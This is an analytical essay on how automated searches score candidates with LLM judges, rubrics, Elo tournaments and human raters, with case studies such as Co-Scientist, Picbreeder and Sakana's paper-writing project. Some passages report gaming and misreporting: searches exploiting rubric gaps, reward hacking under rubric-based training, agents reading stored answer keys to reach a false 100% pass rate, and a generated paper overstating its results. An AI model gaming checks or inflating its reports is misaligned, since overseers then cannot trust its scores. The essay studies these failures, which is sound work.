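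But a judge can be perfectly reliable and still overlook the same fault every time. Averaging ten of its marks would bring the intraclass correlation even closer to 1, but the average would still miss the fault. Testing validity requires comparing the judge's marks with something outside the judge. Zhuge and colleagues compared judges with their human experts. A simple judge, given no record of how the systems had worked, found that GPT-Pilot met 4% of DevAI's requirements, while the experts found that it met 29%.

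Their study also shows that validity can improve. They built a judge out of several components and tested it on the work of OpenHands. When the judge could only answer questions about the project, it agreed with the experts on 65% of requirements. Adding a map of the project and the ability to find and read relevant files raised agreement to 90%, about as good as a typical single expert. The simple judge therefore did poorly at least partly because it had too little information.

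There is less evidence that chart judges are valid. *MatPlotAgent* (2024), which introduced MatPlotBench, found a correlation above 0.8 between people's scores and those of GPT-4V, an earlier model. That correlation was for averages over groups of charts, but a search has to choose between individual charts.

### A perfect score for a poor chart

Suppose a city's transport office wants a chart that shows whether a new timetable has shortened the wait for a bus, and that the average wait was 9.6 minutes before the change and 9.4 after. The decomposer lists six requirements: the chart must be a bar chart, have a title, label both axes, give the units, show the waits before and after the change, and have a legend.

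One candidate chart starts its vertical axis at 9 minutes, so the second bar is two thirds the height of the first and a 2% improvement looks like 33%. The chart meets all six requirements and scores 1.0, so MADE would stop and return it. Another candidate starts its axis at zero but scores 0.83 and ranks below the first because it has no legend, which a chart with two labelled bars hardly needs.

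The judge answered every question correctly. The fault is in the list, and a more capable judge using the same list would choose the same chart. Listing every way a chart can mislead is much harder than listing what a good chart should contain. If someone added a requirement that the axis start at zero, the next candidate might still mislead by comparing a snowy January with a mild May.

Real rubrics have the same bias. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 rubric items in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Of the total weight, 90.2% went to items rewarding an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to items rewarding it for being correct or for leaving something out. After they trained a model against such rubrics, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred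 the original model's answers on 78.4%.

Averaging the requirements causes another problem. A chart that leaves out the waits before the change is useless for the office's purpose, but it scores 0.83, the same as the chart with no legend. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how an answer can make up for missing a critical requirement by meeting easier ones. It also describes a scoring method that treats a group of requirements as a single item, which counts only if all of them are met.

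### Can the rubric change during the search?

Supporters of rubrics mostly accept that a search can exploit a fixed list of requirements, and several groups have proposed remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair a rubric's defects before optimisation starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores against a random subset of the requirements at each step, so that the search has no fixed target to exploit. This would not have helped with the bus chart, which met every requirement in the rubric. People can also check the requirements. For *XIFBench* (2025), a benchmark whose yes-or-no requirements were extracted by GPT-4o, two annotators reviewed the requirements for 10% of the instructions.

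Other systems rewrite the rubric as the candidates change. In *EvoLM* (2026), the rubrics became more concrete during training, and the average requirement grew from 59 characters to 112. For mathematics, 80% of the weight ended up on a single requirement that contained the expected answer. This makes judging much easier, but if the expected answer is wrong, the judge will reward wrong answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the rubric using the model's own responses and measures "vacuous credit", or credit for a requirement the response doesn't really support.

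The rubric and the candidates could drift together while the score keeps rising. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by dividing the search into periods. Within a period, one evaluator scores everything while the search develops other evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on those examples, and the system then deletes all the scores that depended on the old evaluator. For mathematical proofs, the known answers were human grades. The evolved evaluator writes its own rubric of milestones, and it matched those grades better than the fixed graders did.

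The clearest gain was in programming, which shows that a judge can help even where exact tests can determine the final score. Iacob and colleagues added an evolving judge that reviewed the code to a search already guided by tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search without the judge.

In another experiment, they evolved writers and reviewers of scientific papers. A reviewer from a search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, they collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions on the human-written ones. But nobody had established which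 of the AI-written papers deserved rejection, and equal acceptance rates would be right only if the two sets of papers were equally good.

All these safeguards need some known answers. *VeriEvolve* (2026) points out that several systems revise their evaluators but still validate each new one against something outside it, such as a formal verifier, a benchmark or human judgment. JET needed several hundred clothing purchases with known scores. For some kinds of candidate, nobody has collected examples with known scores.

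Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* for limiting the judge's role further. Wahi spent months running systems that rewrote their own prompts to raise a judge's score, for work such as reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. The scoring failed in eleven ways. In one, agents found stored answer keys and reached a 100% pass rate when their true rate was 68%. Rewriting the judge's rubric soon stopped helping. Wahi now treats the judge as an adviser and accepts a change only if it passes fixed checks that the judge can't override. This works for a contract, where code can check some of the facts, but is harder to apply to an essay or a page layout, where fixed checks may have little to test.

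## Third view: compare candidates in tournaments instead of scoring them

A search can reach a rubric's top mark too soon, as with the misleading bus chart. An advocate of tournaments would show the judge two charts side by side and ask which would help the transport office understand waiting times better. The shortened axis is easier to notice next to a chart with a full axis, and nobody has to list it as a fault in advance. The judge can also keep choosing between good candidates, because a comparison has no maximum score.

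Comparison also removes the need for a steady scale. To give a hypothesis 7 out of 10, a judge needs some notion of a 6 and an 8, and has to apply it consistently across thousands of separate calls. Models are poor at this. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models rate research ideas from 1 to 9, and the ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges can reproduce people's average scores without consistently telling stronger proposals from weaker ones.

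Bao and colleagues also used the models' ratings to pick the better of two ideas, and the picks matched scientists' preferences about as often as random picks would. This didn't test tournaments, because the models rated each idea separately, and two nearly identical ratings give little basis for choosing. According to earlier research reviewed in *Who can we trust?* (2026), a judge's verdicts tend to be more stable and closer to people's when it sees both candidates at once.

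### From wins to ratings

A tournament produces a list of wins and losses, which the search has to turn into a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each candidate $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The Elo system, designed for chess, uses the same curve in different units:

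$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings imply a 50% chance of winning. A 200-point lead implies $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or 76%.

Elo ratings can also change after every match. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which ranks reviews of scientific papers, uses the standard rule:

$$R'_A = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the chance of winning implied by the ratings, and $K$ scales the change in rating. With $K = 32$, a newcomer rated 1,200 gains 24 points if it beats a candidate rated 1,400 but drops only 8 if it loses.

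Solving the formula for the gap gives $400 \log_{10}(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the win rate. If a judge prefers one candidate 60% of the time, the gap is only about 70 points. The gap measures how consistently the judge prefers a candidate, not how much better the candidate is. If a judge always chose the hypothesis with one extra reference, no finite gap would fit the results, however trivial the difference.

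Suppose hypothesis A beats hypothesis B in 60% of their matches. After 100 matches, the 95% range for the Elo rating gap between them runs from 3 to 144 points. After 1,000 it runs from 49 to 93, and after 10,000 from 64 to 77. More matches reduce the random error. But if A and B are equally good, and A wins more often only because its wording is more confident, the correct gap is zero, and more matches only narrow the range around a wrong value of about 70 points.

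### How Co-Scientist runs its tournament

The best-known search of this kind is Google's Co-Scientist. Google announced it in February 2025, and *Nature* published a full account in May 2026 by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models then work on it:

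1. The generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. Some of them come out of a simulated debate, in which the model writes the parts of several experts.
2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It starts with a quick review to discard obvious failures, then searches the literature to check correctness and novelty. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one by one.
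3. The ranking agent enters the hypothesis in the tournament with a rating of 1,200 and runs its matches.
4. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders. It may combine several, simplify one, fill a gap in the reasoning or deliberately try something different.
5. The meta-review agent summarises the faults and winning patterns that recur in reviews and matches. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

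Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the last step with a search for drugs to treat ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Perhaps 90% of reviews would point out that a proposed drug has trouble passing from the blood into the brain. The summary ensures that every later review checks for this problem.

Matches between top-ranked hypotheses are debates over several turns about novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked hypotheses are compared in a single turn, which takes less computing. The ranking agent is more likely to match similar hypotheses, using a similarity map that another agent maintains, and it prioritizes new and highly ranked ones. This puts computing where it is most useful, because a new hypothesis has no record yet and the order near the top determines what the scientist reads first. However, hypotheses about different mechanisms are matched less often,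 so their relative ratings depend on fewer direct results. A good hypothesis that loses early by bad luck also has less chance to recover.

The evolution agent adds each new version of a hypothesis as a separate competitor and never edits or replaces the existing one, so a rewrite that introduces a mistake can't erase the sound original. In the earlier paper abstract example, this rule would have kept the good version from round 5, though not at the top of the ranking.

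The tournament is only part of the evaluator. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains that most of the system's computation goes into checking hypotheses against scientific literature and data. A tournament alone can't detect that the winning hypothesis had been published before if all the candidates look new. In the *Nature* article, the reflection agent rated the novelty of already published ideas at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

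### From exam questions to open hypotheses

To test whether the ratings reflected correctness, Google's researchers used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Co-Scientist produced and rated many answers to each question. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) reported in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* that higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct. The top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time.

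The main text of the *Nature* article doesn't repeat that figure, but it adds tests of the separate agents, some with weaker results. One measure was AUC, the chance that a review scores a correct solution above a wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Reviews of GPQA answers reached an AUC of 0.643 without web search and 0.651 with it. On a dataset the team constructed, feedback from the meta-review agent raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.597. The evolution agent helped more on GPQA, raising precision from 70.9% to 75.4%. These tests used Gemini 2.0, and Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

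A tournament can still produce a good ranking from weak verdicts like these if the mistakes are random. The GPQA correlation suggests that this works to some extent for questions with right answers, but it is much weaker evidence about open hypotheses. Gemini can judge many GPQA matches by solving the question itself and picking the answer that agrees with its solution, which nobody can do for an untested hypothesis.

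GPQA also tests agreement with what experts already know, whereas a research hypothesis should go beyond it. A judge could do well on GPQA and still rank a correct but surprising hypothesis low because the literature offers little support for it. The ability to spot factual mistakes and bad reasoning probably does carry over, since hypotheses contain those too. The result therefore supports using ratings to weed out flawed hypotheses more than it supports using them to choose the best of the sound ones.

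A closer test would use real discoveries that the system could not have read about. Co-Scientist was tested this way once. Researchers asked it how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, end up in many species of bacteria. They had found the answer in experiments but had not yet published it. The top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts. This is better evidence for the ranking than GPQA, because the question was still unsolved outside the group, but it is a single case.

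*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, has a weaker outside check with more cases. It includes machine-learning papers submitted to a conference, and the judge wasn't given the conference's decisions. The papers' own hypotheses did better against the models' hypotheses when the conference had accepted the paper.

### What a rising rating means

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten periods and recorded the best rating and the average of the ten best ratings in each period. Both rose as the system used more computation. For 15 of the goals, experts had also written their own best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually rated higher than these guesses and the answers of other leading models of the time, and the ratings showed no sign of levelling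 off.

The earlier and later hypotheses competed in the same tournament, so the rise shows that the judge preferred the later ones, but not that they were better. Gottweis and Natarajan write that the ratings are "not based on an independent ground truth". In Co-Scientist, Gemini writes the hypotheses, argues both sides of the debate and picks the winner. Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo, its system that learned Go partly by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program that beats its earlier versions has become better at Go.

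*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) lists several documented biases in LLM judges, including a preference for their own model's writing. This preference matters less within Co-Scientist's own tournament, because Gemini wrote nearly all the entries and the bias helps them all. It matters much more for the claim that the system overtook the experts, who wrote their guesses in their own words.

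The larger problem within the tournament is that the judge probably makes the same factual errors as the writer, so no match will expose them. The meta-review agent also passes on what tends to win. Later hypotheses could rise because they contain fewer mistakes or because they include more of what Gemini tends to rate highly, and the ratings would look the same in both cases.

Outside judges can help separate these explanations. Gottweis and colleagues had two OpenAI models and two Google models rank the outputs for the 15 goals, and all four put Co-Scientist first. OpenAI's models shared the preference, so it isn't just Gemini recognising its own style, although models from different companies can also share errors. The preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judges from different providers don't always agree. For *EvoScientist* (2026), another system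 that generates research ideas, three annotators with PhD-level training made the same kind of comparisons as the model judge.

### Experts and laboratory tests

The experts who had set 11 of the 15 goals ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models for those goals, without knowing which model had produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best. The experts also gave it the highest marks for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

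Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from ranking four systems at random, and with only 11 goals the standard error of that random average is about 0.34. Its ranks add up to 26, compared with 27.5 expected by chance, so if one expert had placed it two ranks lower on one goal, it would have done worse than chance. Gottweis and colleagues say that the expert preferences seem to agree with the Elo ratings, but also that the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

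The laboratory results are more striking, but they don't test the tournament alone. In the first study of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs, and three of the five reduced the survival of cancer cells. In a second round, Co-Scientist had to find candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against the disease. Experts picked three, and one of them, a compound called KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar and of non-cancerous control cells at 180. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, more than the control cells did. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that any treatment would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

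The 2025 announcement described promising activity for every liver fibrosis treatment that Co-Scientist suggested. The *Nature* article reports a more limited result. Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and two of the resulting targets led to significant effects in miniature livers grown from human cells.

In each of these studies, experts chose from a list that the tournament had already sorted, so the successes could be due to good hypotheses, good ranking or good choices by the experts. To isolate the effect of the ranking, someone would have to also test a sample of low-rated hypotheses and check whether fewer of them worked. The article describes no such comparison.

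### Order effects and cycles

Models often favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks A over B 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. If A always comes first, it leads by 147 Elo points. If each comes first in half the matches, A wins 60% of them and leads by 70.

Randomising the order of the candidates, as *ReviewerToo* does, turns a steady bias into random error that averages out over more matches. *ReviewerToo* also removes names and standardises the formatting so that the judge can't guess who wrote a review. Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many comparisons but cancels the bias directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked better than random order for stronger judges. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps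 a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise picks the winner at random. It also lets the judge express no preference, because forcing a choice between two equally good or bad candidates only adds noise. In Co-Scientist, replacing a simple comparison with a debate reduced the position bias.

Cycles are harder to deal with. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happened when a judge compared three systems' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4% of instructions when the systems were far apart in quality and 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in quality, which is not much better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each match.

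When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, the cycles between whole systems disappeared. A tournament of hypotheses can't average this way, because each candidate is a single text. Co-Scientist's schedule may even make cycles more common, because it favours matches between similar hypotheses, and Gottweis and colleagues found that these tend to be close in quality. They acknowledge Elo's limitations, citing research on how cycles affect it, but still consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

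There is a simple check for cycles that needs no extra matches. If all $n$ candidates play each other once and candidate $i$ wins $s_i$ matches, the number of three-way cycles is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

Pokharel and colleagues recommend the *coefficient of consistency*, $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest number of cycles possible with $n$ candidates. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With five candidates, $T_{\max}$ is 5. Suppose one candidate beats everyone, another beats the remaining three, and those three form a cycle. Then $T$ is 1 and $\zeta$ is 0.8, but the winner is clear because the cycle is at the bottom. If the top three form the cycle instead, $\zeta$ is still 0.8, but the choice of winner among them is arbitrary. A search should therefore check where the cycles are as well as how many there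 are.

Pokharel and colleagues point out that the coefficient can't detect a bias that the judge applies consistently. A judge that always chose the longer text would get a perfect 1. As a separate test, they recommend rerunning the whole tournament and comparing the two rankings. When they had models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run.

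One remedy, from Xu and colleagues, is to have every system play every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the matches, instead of comparing each system with one fixed opponent. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) tries to reduce the cycles before computing any ranking, and *Who can we trust?* combines several judges after estimating how reliable each one is.

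### The pool and the number of matches

An Elo rating depends on who else is in the pool. The winner of each match takes points from the loser, so if everyone enters at 1,200, the average stays at 1,200. A hypothesis that beats each of nine equally weak rivals 76% of the time settles at about 1,380. Against nine stronger rivals that each beat it 76% of the time, the same hypothesis would settle at about 1,020. Ratings for different research goals therefore can't be compared, and a tournament has a winner even if every candidate is bad.

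Adding a candidate of known quality can give the ratings a fixed reference. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) enters the abstract of a real paper on the same question in the tournament and tracks how far the generated hypotheses are above or below it. A single reference is risky when preferences are cyclic. Xu and colleagues found that models ranked differently when compared with Llama-3-70B than when compared with Claude-3-Opus, so several references would be safer.

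Comparing every pair also requires many more matches as the pool grows. A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 matches if each pair is compared in both orders, and a thousand make nearly half a million pairs. But a complete set of results allows a simple ranking by wins minus losses, an idea that goes back to the thirteenth century. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) ranks translations this way.

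Larger pools need a schedule that chooses which candidates to compare. Xu and colleagues propose one modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments. It compares each new model with models close to its current estimated strength. Adding a model to a ranking of 1,000 takes 10 comparisons instead of 999, and the ranking is nearly as good as one built from comparing every pair. But each of these comparisons covers a whole set of instructions. A single verdict on two hypotheses is much less reliable, so a search using this schedule would need to repeat its comparisons.

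The closer the leading candidates are, the more repeats a tournament needs. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where human experts choose between research ideas from different AI systems, an agent called AI-Researcher is rated 177 points above the model it runs on. That implies it wins about 73% of their matches, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The intervals of the three leading systems overlap slightly, so their order is less certain. When candidates in a search are that close, all of them should stay available as parents, and the user should see them all, not just the one ranked first.

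## Fourth view: people should do the scoring

When a tournament can't determine which of its leading candidates is best, the user has to choose. Supporters of the fourth view want people to choose throughout the search. Suppose a program is tuning a hearing aid. The wearer wants speech to sound clear and comfortable, and only the wearer can tell whether it does. A model might predict the wearer's judgment, but if the prediction differs from that judgment, the prediction is wrong.

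*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, contrasts interactive evolution with the conventional approach, which was to model a person's judgment and optimise against the model. Interactive evolution keeps the person in the search as a "black box" who marks candidates without having to explain the marks. Fourteen of the surveyed papers dealt with fitting hearing aids.

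The case for human scoring is strongest where quality is a matter of taste. A mathematician can be wrong about whether a proof is valid, so a person scoring proofs is just another substitute for a verifier, though perhaps a better one. Even in design, someone has to decide whose judgment counts. The transport office's chart is for bus passengers, and the designer who picks it may misjudge what they will understand.

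### Biomorphs and the limit of 20 generations

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind in 1986. It drew small branching figures called biomorphs, and a few genes set the number and angles of the branches. The user picked a favourite, the program drew mutated copies, and after enough rounds some of the figures looked like insects. Karl Sims, a computer artist, evolved equations that calculate the colour of every pixel in an image. At his 1993 exhibit *Genetic Images*, museum visitors picked pictures from several displays, and their choices became the parents of the next generation.

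By 2001 researchers had also applied the method to music, industrial design and the lighting of computer-generated scenes. In the lighting work, it helped people with little or no experience but made no significant difference to experienced designers, who worked quickly by hand because they knew what they wanted. The method seems to suit people who can recognise a good result but can't produce one.

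Takagi puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations because users get tired. One drawing program in the survey shows 20 images at a time, so a user would see at most about 400 in a search. One person spending a minute on each of FunSearch's million or so samples would need roughly eight years of full-time work to judge them all.

People also score the same image differently at different times, but this mattered less than fatigue. In simulations based on measured fluctuations in human ratings, it had little effect on the search.

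### How Picbreeder shared the work

Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida opened in 2007, got past the fatigue limit by letting users continue one another's work. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, describe the process:

1. The user starts from 15 random images or from an image that someone has already published.
2. The user selects the images they like, anywhere from one to 14 of them.
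3. The program combines and mutates the selected images to make 15 new ones.
4. The user repeats this until an image seems worth keeping, then publishes it.
5. Anyone can *branch* the published image, which means continuing its evolution in a direction of their own. The original stays on the site unchanged.

A small network of mathematical functions draws each image by computing each pixel's brightness and colour from its position. Sine functions, for example, produce repetition, and bell-shaped ones produce symmetry. Mutations add functions and connections, so later images can be more intricate.

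By August 2010 users had published over 7,500 images. The average image took 20 generations in its own session but 151 in total, spread over about ten sessions. Longer histories produced larger networks but not more popular images. Top-rated images averaged 154 generations, hardly more than the rest, and the correlation between an image's generations and its rating was only 0.09.

Branching also means users don't have to agree. The Living Image Project, a similar website, pooled 300 votes to choose each new generation. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and produced 25 generations, and users who wanted different things had no way to coordinate. On Picbreeder, one person's choice was enough to produce a new generation, and unpopular images remained available as parents. The published averages imply that only about 37% of the top-rated images had a top-rated parent, so a search that bred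 only from the favourites would have missed most of the top-rated images that didn't.

### Trying to breed the same images on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder images and tried to re-evolve each one automatically. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm and its way of drawing images, but replaced the user with a score for how closely an image matched the target. The score compared the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. They did 20 runs for each target, with 150 images per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

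| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The 74 generations that led to the Skull contained about 1,100 images, while each failed attempt to match it went through 4.5 million. Complexity doesn't fully explain the failures, because the Warp's network had only 9 functions, one fewer than the Eye's. Even the successful runs found clumsy solutions. The original Crescent used 7 functions, but the new versions averaged 20, because the search improved the match piece by piece and added structure each time.

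Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the images on the way to a target don't look like the target. The Skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them weren't trying to make a skull. A search that scores images by their resemblance to the target would discard these ancestors. If they are right, a more accurate comparison would make the search worse, because it would discard such images more reliably.

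The algorithm had already produced this skull, so an inability to make skulls doesn't explain the result. Woolley and Stanley also checked whether the score was faulty by giving the search the correct network for the Simple image and leaving it only five connection weights to tune. The search succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

### Should a search have a fixed objective?

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to science funding and education. They argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less likely anyone is to recognise the steps that lead to it, so measuring progress towards the goal can steer people away from it. They recommend exploring whatever is new and interesting instead.

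Some of the evidence comes from *novelty search*, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that an objective can misdirect a search. In a deceptive maze, for example, heading straight for the exit leads to a dead end. According to Woolley and Stanley, novelty search solved such mazes more often and more quickly than a search that rewarded progress towards the objective.

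One reply is that the Skull became a target only after users had found it. Picbreeder's users had gone through more than 140,000 generations, or about two million images, and nobody knows how often another two million would include a skull. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. They see Picbreeder's real result as a steady supply of interesting images, not any particular one. That is a fair account of its success, but it doesn't help someone who needs a specific result, such as a chart of bus waiting times.

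Resemblance to a finished product is also an unusual score. FunSearch scored cap sets only by size, so it could keep a strange program that found a larger set. The mazes show that performance scores can mislead too, but the records set by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show that some fixed objectives work very well.

Hersh (2015) reviews the book favourably in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* and takes a milder lesson from it, that rewarding novelty is a better way to reach a difficult goal. In this view, reaching the goal remains the test of success, so a search could choose parents because they are new or interesting and still certify the winner against a fixed requirement.

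None of this establishes that people should do the scoring. Novelty search uses no human rater, and people also do badly when they breed images towards a fixed picture. Picbreeder's users picked out images that seemed interesting before anyone knew where they would lead. A judge could be asked to do the same, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Spending 300 judgments on 5,000 candidates

Few projects can draw on a community like Picbreeder's. Suppose a search has produced 5,000 page layouts, of which 50 are excellent, and one designer is willing to make 300 judgments. Comparing every pair would take about 12.5 million judgments, and even scoring each layout once would take 5,000. If the designer looks at 300 layouts chosen at random, about three of them will be excellent.

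Now suppose a model ranks all 5,000 and passes its top 300 to the designer. Even if this screen is mediocre and lets through only 40% of the excellent layouts, the designer sees 20 of them instead of three. But the designer doesn't see the other 30, which are probably of kinds that the model ranks too low. A quick check of the rejects is unlikely to reveal this, because a random sample of 30 would include an excellent layout only about one time in six.

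Choosing the right questions saves more effort. If a model gives layout A a 99% chance of beating layout B, the designer's answer provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when the chance is 50%. However, a prediction of 50% can mean either that the model hasn't learned the designer's taste or that the designer has no preference. In the second case, the answer is random and the question is wasted.

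A method called *query by committee* helps to tell these apart. With a model trained on the designer's answers, it could run like this:

1. The designer compares 60 random pairs from the 300 layouts that passed the screen.
2. The system describes each layout $i$ by a list of measurements $x_i$, such as the amount of white space and the number of fonts. It then finds the weights $w$ that best fit the answers under the formula

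$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_i - x_j)}}.$$

3. It repeats the fit ten times, each time on a different random selection of the answers. This gives a committee of ten models.
4. It looks for pairs on which the committee disagrees. If five models give A a 90% chance and five give it 10%, the designer's answer will show which five are closer. If all ten give A 50%, the designer probably has no preference and the system skips the pair.
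5. The designer answers 20 of these questions and the system refits the committee. After nine such rounds, the designer has made 240 judgments.
6. The committee scores all 5,000 layouts, including those that the first screen rejected. The designer spends the last 60 judgments on the highest scorers.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with each layout's strength calculated from its measurements, so it can score layouts that nobody has compared. That gives some of the excellent rejects another chance. But if a preference depends on something missing from the measurements, the committee can't learn it, and all ten models would make the same mistake.

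Predicting users' ratings is an older idea than language models, and Takagi counted 16 papers on it. It becomes riskier if the search then breeds thousands of new layouts using the committee's scores, because the committee becomes a substitute evaluator that the search can exploit. The 240 answers about ordinary layouts are a poor guide to the odd ones a long search may produce, so the designer has to save some judgments for new layouts as they appear.

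### People inside automated research

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) used an expert's time mainly to decide what to test. The system combined recent papers with examples of working code to propose about 2,000 experiments on AI agents in virtual environments. The expert looked through a sample until they had 50 ideas that seemed feasible and different enough from one another, then commented briefly on each, for example by suggesting a better metric. The system tried each idea five times. It flagged 19 results as interesting, and six of these passed all the later reviews.

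Without any human input, 100 ideas produced only two results that passed an internal review, a success rate of 2% compared with 12% for the expert's 50 ideas. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the automatic run was a pilot, and it removed both the expert's selection and the comments, so it can't separate their effects. When Jansen and colleagues reran the 50 chosen ideas without comments, four of the six discoveries appeared again. The system's results vary so much from run to run that the loss of the other two could easily be luck. The evidence that selecting ideas helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that comments help, though both samples are small.

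*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Sakana AI in which people had a different role. The team wanted to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of sending error signals backwards through a network. Researchers chose this direction, selected the benchmarks and wrote the first rubrics, while code scored the candidates. One rubric prohibited hidden ways of getting the same information as backpropagation. A program that broke this rule could have scored well while defeating the purpose of the project.

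The researchers also checked the finished paper. Where it claimed that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one but the results were comparable, they changed the text to say that it performed on par. They removed several citations that didn't support the text and added one to the original work on the method, which survives only on an archived web page. In all, they deleted 11% of the generated manuscript and inserted new text amounting to 18% of its length. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted the paper. After the reviewers' comments, the team deleted another 16% and inserted 33%, so outside readers prompted more rewriting than the team's own check had. There was no version without human help to compare it with, but people did catch an overstated claim and unsupported citations.

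In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the scientist edits, regenerates or chooses the next hypothesis in every round, with help from an agent that explains the research so far. This takes more attention than setting the direction once, but it lets the scientist change course before the system does more work on a poor idea. Attention may be the scarcer resource, since in the case studies in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), checking the agents' results generally replaced technical implementation as the step that limited a project.

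### Whose judgment, and of what?

When people do the scoring, the scores may come from very few of them. Picbreeder had over 85,000 visits in its first three years but only about 500 registered users. The ten most prolific users published over half of the top-rated images, and one person published about a third of all the images.

Raters also disagree. The three conference reviewers of Sakana's paper recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. In the CodeScientist study, all three outside reviewers agreed on whether a result met the minimum standard of soundness for 14 of the 19 results, and on whether it was novel for 11. Picbreeder's users could each follow their own taste, but a laboratory that can afford only one experiment has to choose it even when its raters disagree.

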